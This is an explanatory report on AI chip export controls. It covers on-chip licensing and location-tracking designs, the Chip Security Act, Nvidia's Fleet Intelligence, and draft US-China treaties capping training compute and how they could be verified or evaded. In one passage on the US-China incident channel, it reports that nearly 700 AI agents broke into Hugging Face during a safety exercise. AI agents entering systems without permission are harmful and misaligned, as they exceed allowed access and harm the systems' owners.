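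The researcher James Petrie proposes a design in which thousands of small circuits on the chip each control a piece of essential logic. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip works. The owner must keep obtaining signed licences to refill it, or the chip stops working properly. Each circuit needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave enough room for protection against attack.

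Petrie and colleagues propose another design that puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would monitor everything that goes in and out. It could record how much computing a training run used, or help prove that a developer did not use certain data. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its keys and could disable the chip permanently. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down.

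Software outside a chip can already help classify what the chip is doing. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are trying to hide what they do. It also does not distinguish the military training that worries Washington from civilian training.

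Ansari cites an estimate that a leading chip company would need 18 months to four years to develop full controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. Chips already in use would not gain the controls, and by then Chinese buyers might have good domestic chips without them.

China would also possess the chips. Ansari thinks a state could probably break into a few but would find it impractical to do this to thousands, one at a time. He therefore thinks the controls need not be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. Inspectors would still have to examine some of the chips after delivery.

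### An exemption from licensing

In October 2023 BIS invited comments on technical features that might let it exempt a powerful chip from the licence requirement. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined two such designs in 2024.

The "fixed set" design would let a chip exchange data quickly only with a group of chips chosen in advance. BIS had suggested limiting links outside the group to under one gigabyte a second. A company could use the group to run trained models or train small ones, but could not easily combine thousands of chips to train a large one. The other design, "offline licensing", would cut a chip's performance to 1% when its digital licence expired.

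Under such an exemption, a company in China could buy the chip without applying to BIS, because the chip's design would limit the risk. The exemption would also give manufacturers a commercial reason to build the controls. The present rules do not, because they impose the same licence requirement on a chip with strong built-in limits as on one without.

The case for the fixed set has weakened because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but training methods improve during the years that a chip with a fixed limit stays in use.

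Offline licensing avoids this problem, but the American government must decide whether to renew each licence when it expires. The buyer would not have to apply for an export licence but would need regular renewals to keep using an expensive data centre. BIS has not adopted either exemption.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in late March 2026, soon after the Super Micro indictment.

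The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. It does not require every chip to report its location. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill requires neither tracking technology nor remote shut-off, and lets Commerce waive some of the rules. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the text counts site audits as a chip security mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so owners may have time to prepare.

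Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for decades. Eastland writes that the latest version of the Act requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

The Act requires verification but does not promise easier exports in return. Three companies that make location technology told Congress that better checks would speed up export approvals, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), but these companies would profit from the law. The defence bill would also include the AI OVERWATCH Act, which in its latest form would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chinese companies would therefore accept tracking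 without getting better chips.

### What Nvidia has built

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

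In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, tracking software that was optional for customers. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also keep visiting customers after delivery.

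EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses server data and signal delay to estimate location. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it would confirm a location during an audit or said when the tracking requirement starts. Nvidia also has not announced a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

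The Fleet Intelligence software so far monitors roughly 0.5% of the about 20 million advanced AI chips that the research group Epoch AI has counted worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of treaty verification, uses the same count.

It also seems poorly suited to the chips the United States has licensed for China. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works on Hopper chips, which include the H200, but offers cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin families. Without that proof, an owner might be able to send false data. Nvidia could perhaps add the proof for Hopper chips, since they already contain suitable keys.

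None of the licence conditions BIS has published, including the nine in the January 2026 rule for the H200, requires chips' locations to be verified by signal. The approved status for data centres, which BIS abolished in November, did require operators to keep inventories and report twice a year. The licences for G42 and Humain have reporting conditions, but the government has not published them in full.

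Exporters would welcome a link between tracking and approval. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if this helped it get licences. BIS has not said that using Fleet Intelligence would help exporters get licences.

### The fear of a back door

On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. Eight days later China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways to enter or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

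Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence that the H20 had such functions. In August Nvidia's security chief argued that chips should never have them, because hackers could use them too. Reuters reported the same month that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some server shipments to catch smugglers. The devices were separate from the chips, but the report is unlikely to have reassured Chinese buyers.

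Beijing also had commercial reasons to discourage sales of the H20, so its complaint may exaggerate its fear of tracking. But a cautious buyer could still share that fear, because the government that wants the check is also trying to limit the buyer's computing power.

The risk depends on what the chip's function is. A location test needs only a signed answer and reveals little about the owner's work. A usage meter could reveal how large a company's training runs are. An off-switch would let whoever holds the keys disable a data centre during a crisis. Foster plans to propose a law that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate before it could connect. This requirement is close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared.

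Owners of Nvidia chips already rely on firmware that only Nvidia can sign, so Nvidia could in principle misuse an update now. A location test would therefore add less technical risk than it first seems. However, a law requiring the test would give the US government a formal role, and buyers could not rule out that later updates would add other functions.

### Proposed safeguards for the buyer

One response is to publish the design of the part that performs the check. Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor from open designs, which Chinese engineers could study. The part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on customers' servers only reads data, and it is already open source, so customers can see what it collects. But the data go to Nvidia's cloud service, and customers have to trust how Nvidia handles them there.

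An open design also does not prove that the factory followed it. The two governments could jointly pick chips at random from a shipment and take them apart. China would look for hidden circuits before the chips went into use, and the United States could examine other samples later for tampering. This would destroy some expensive chips, and both governments would need to agree on laboratories they trusted.

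Independent auditors could limit what the American government learns, for example by telling BIS only whether a site passed. Avellar and Grunewald favour auditors because BIS has too few staff, but the accreditation scheme they propose does not exist yet. They also want BIS to accredit the auditors. That might suit Malaysia, but China would not see those auditors as neutral and would probably want a say in choosing them.

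Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips should require approval from all or most of a group of governments before performing certain operations. The United States could not then shut down a Chinese data centre on its own. But if every government had a veto, China could break the agreement and then block a shutdown. Under majority rule, the result would depend on which countries were in the group. Ansari found no prototype of shared control and no settled plan for what would happen if a government failed to respond.

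There is no public record of the United States and China jointly testing any of these safeguards on AI chips. Rivals have tested other monitoring equipment together, as in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each country's test site to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of nuclear tests. Both governments had already signed a treaty setting that limit, so they knew what the equipment had to measure. The United States and China have not agreed on a limit on AI compute that the safeguards could be used to check.

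## Proposals for negotiated limits on AI compute

Researchers have drafted agreements that would limit AI compute and give countries access to chips in return for accepting the limit. This would change the purpose of export controls. At present one government decides what its rival may buy, but under a treaty all members would apply the same controls to non-members, and a country could get chips by letting inspectors in. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

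The usual model for these proposals is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Its members may not export nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check how the country uses it. CoCom, which coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War, never made the Soviet Union a standing offer of exports in return for inspections.

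### Chips in return for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". It would need only a few governments to start, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the production of advanced chips. These companies would sell large quantities of the newest chips only to countries that a new International AI Agency had found compliant with its safety and security standards.

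Under the agreement, a compliant country would make its AI companies report their largest training runs, assess the risks and submit the finished models to tests, but the agreement would not cap how much computing anyone does. When Belfield wrote, 10²⁶ operations was becoming the usual threshold for this extra scrutiny, and he expected it to rise.

The checks would grow over time. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a register, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Random audits of suppliers would follow, then security features in the chips. The agency would begin by checking published documents and might later inspect data centres. Belfield thinks this could take decades, noting that the IAEA did not agree its model terms for inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

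A country that failed to comply would lose access to new chips until it met the standards again. Belfield considers this a serious penalty because chips go out of date quickly, so a country cannot avoid the penalty by stockpiling them.

He expects China to stay out of the agreement at first because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the existing controls and American fears of espionage. He argues that the agreement would still be fairer to China than those controls, which in 2024 cut off all access to advanced chips and offered no way to earn it back.

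That argument has lost some force since January 2026. China can now buy the H200, subject to American licences, without opening its AI industry to an international agency, and it refused many of those chips. An offer would have to include better chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell family, which Congress is trying to keep out of China.

### A ban above 10²⁴ operations

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they draft a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects such AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods.

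The United States and China would govern the treaty together through an executive council, and each would have a veto. Other countries could join. The draft sorts the training of new AI models by the number of operations it takes:

- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
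- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

People could keep using existing models, but could not spend more than 10²³ operations on training them further. The main limit is low enough that the treaty would forbid a company from repeating the training of DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2024. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

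Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspection. Each government would have 120 days to give the treaty's technical body a register of these chips' locations and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Either side could also ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site.

The treaty would reverse American chip policy towards China. It would set a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members and a presumption of denial for sales to everyone else. Nvidia could therefore sell China its best existing chips, as long as inspectors tracked them. But the treaty would restrict research into better AI chips and require both Washington and Beijing to consent to any sale of chipmaking machines.

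If one member accused another of a breach, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres to stop the development of superintelligence.

A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even after it left, other members could attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers may fail, as North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

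### Checking what a rival's chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if they signed a treaty on AI development. They do not propose a treaty themselves, and they leave the limit and the penalties to negotiators. They list possible mechanisms for three tasks: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that a government has tested the AI model it claims to have tested.

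For the second task, a data centre's operator could declare how each chip's time was used, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both governments trust. The operator would then have to show that the remaining, unchecked chip hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Ruling out a hidden run gets harder as sites grow. An H100 working at half its top 8-bit speed needs about 281,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. A site with 10,000 of them has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of that time to rule out a run of that size. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99.6%. An operator could also hide a run by spreading it over several months or sites.

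Inspectors could avoid some of this accounting by limiting connections between chips, as in the "fixed set" design that RAND examined. During training, chips constantly exchange large sets of corrections to the model, but a chip answering a user's question sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see the operator's code.

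Some chips can create a sealed environment for testing models that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. It could also confirm that the tested model is the one in use. The two researchers doubt that current chips could keep the data secret from a determined government.

Most of the proposed verification methods need years of development. The researchers argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, a government that does not trust the location a chip reports can send someone to count the chips. This requires the host country to admit foreign inspectors, which China has often been reluctant to do.

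| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | US and allied chip producers first, probably without China | US and China lead, others join | US and China as the main example |
| Limit | No cap on training; only compliant countries can import many advanced chips | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed from 10²² | Left to negotiators |
| Checks | Chip register, supplier audits, later site inspections | Chip register, on-site monitoring, surprise inspections, interviews with researchers | Inspections, chip accounts, slow connections, sealed tests |
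| Penalty | No new advanced chips | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | Not covered |
| Way out | Access returns once the country complies | 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters | Not covered |

### How small a site could break the limit

Rearranging the earlier formula for a customer's total operations gives the time a group of chips needs to reach a limit. An H100 performs about 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If 1,000 of them run at 50% of that speed, they reach 10²⁴ operations in 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5), or about a million seconds. That is just under 12 days. (The example in the previous section took 30 days because it assumed 16-bit numbers and 40% of top speed.)

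Scher and colleagues make the same calculation for other sizes, and set deadlines for finding each:

| H100-class chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for finding groups of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
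| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For the smaller groups, each deadline is about as long as the chips would need to break the limit. But the 1,000-chip sites may be hard to find. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. At 700 watts per chip, 1,000 H100s draw only 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which is unlikely to stand out in a satellite image.

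These limits are far stricter than any current export control. The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is about 47 times the computing power of 16 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The 75,000 chips that BIS approved for Alibaba could reach that total in under four hours if they all worked together. A treaty on these terms would have to control how China used its chips, because the United States has already agreed to sell China far more than are needed to reach the limit.

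### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House said the channel should help de-escalate serious incidents involving AI, and the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits. It did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal.

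In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo, who has criticised the chip controls, suggested that one trigger for a warning might be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious one must be before they notify each other.

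The American and Chinese accounts differ over what the talks are about. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, which Trump prefers. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. Beijing also described it as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). American officials have talked more about preventing accidents. The Chinese wording leaves more room to bring up access to technology.

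The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). That month Bessent told an audience that the United States had "begun that important work." He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). It is unclear whether officials have held a formal session since September.

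Neither the announced terms nor Bessent's reported remarks mention chips or limits on compute. Bessent also leads the trade talks, so he could link the two subjects, but there is no sign that he has. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who criticised the H200 licences, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries now allow.

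The channel matches an early step in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. They suggest starting with joint declarations and secure lines between officials, then exchanging confidential information about data centres and giving notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after that. Notice of training runs would be the first real test, because it would require each government to reveal something its rival wants to know.

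### Calls from the AI companies

Some of the companies that would have to obey a limit have asked for slower development. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

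The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that month and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. In October, current and recently departed employees of the companies testified to New York's city council about the risks, according to the broadcaster KSAT.

Someone can support slowing AI development without supporting sharing chips. In his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued for strict controls to keep China behind. Evaluators invited by Anthropic could give the public some assurance, but Beijing would have little reason to trust them unless it could help choose them or check their work.

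The White House has not adopted the idea of a slower pace. In late September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," the Associated Press reported. Days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it sets no limit on compute.

### Hidden chips

The most obvious way to cheat would be to keep some chips out of the register. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thousand of these chips, 1% of the lower figure, would be enough to break the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days.

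Scher and Thiergart propose looking for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, interviews with technicians and rewards for owners who hand chips in. Whistleblowers would get asylum. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites.

The low limit is also a safeguard because a small breach would not produce a leading model. At the same speed, 1,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in four months would take about 10,000 chips, which intelligence agencies would be more likely to find. The objection therefore seems manageable for a while, as long as developers do not learn to do much more with less computing.

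### Chips made in China

Belfield's agreement would work only while the newest chips came from the countries that signed it. In 2024 he thought China was years, if not decades, from replacing those chips. As Huawei's chips improve, the threat to withhold American ones will matter less.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues deals with this by including China. Inspectors would monitor every factory that makes AI chips, including China's, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. This would solve the technical problem, but it would require China to open to inspectors the industry it built to escape American pressure. In return, China would get foreign chips with a presumption of approval, though the United States could still veto sales of the machines China needs to make its own.

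### A limit that would have to keep falling

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and 1,000 hidden chips could train it in 12 days. A single invention can also reduce the computing needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is thought to have cut it by a factor of about seven.

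One reply is to lower the limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with less computing. But a limit that falls to a third of its previous level each year would soon cover ordinary computers. Inspectors could not monitor these, and Scher and colleagues think they should not.

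The proposal would therefore ban the research itself. Governments would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters admit that a research ban is normally a bad idea, but see no alternative. They think the ban is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. However, a useful idea can fit in a short paper, and a few people with ordinary computers could develop one without anyone noticing.

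AI systems might also do some of the research. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models were not clearly capable enough for this to matter much. If they were wrong, or if models have improved enough since, inspectors would have to check what finished models are working on as well as watch for training. The drafters do not know how hard that would be. This objection is the least well answered, because the checks on chips lose value if the research ban fails.

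### The American lead

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the United States' lead in AI. American companies could keep using existing models but not build better ones while China caught up with what was already legal. The US officials who justify the chip controls as a way to keep the largest possible lead could refuse for this reason alone.

The drafters reply that the US lead is short and would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that nobody could control. In 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. Someone who thinks the chance is much smaller, or the danger from China greater, can accept every technical part of their plan and still reject it.

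Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States might not need a treaty, at least for a time, if strong chip controls and better security against theft kept advanced AI within its borders. It could then regulate its own companies. This would be simpler than a treaty, but China would still have strong reasons to resist the controls.

### The temptation to cheat

Each government would be safest if both obeyed the limit, but either might gain a great advantage by being the only one to break it. The drafters hope that leaders who understood the danger would see a race as a loss for both sides. Inspections would then reassure each government that the other was not racing in secret.

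The enforcement rules are less reassuring. The executive council must approve every surprise inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this rule would let either government block an inspection of its own sites. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

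The draft treaty assumes that both countries will keep spying on each other, and it would let a member act alone against a serious breach. A government that suspected cheating could therefore impose its own sanctions, but if those failed, the remaining options in the draft include cyberattacks and air strikes. The inspection rule would be easy to rewrite, but it would be harder to get two nuclear powers to accept inspections that they could not veto.

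Another difficulty is that a country with 100,000 H100s could openly abandon the treaty and perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. The drafters considered stronger barriers, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips, but left them out of the main text. They also decided against destroying existing chips, because people could still use them safely. Belfield's penalty would take effect slowly, since a country cut off from new chips could keep using the ones it had for years.
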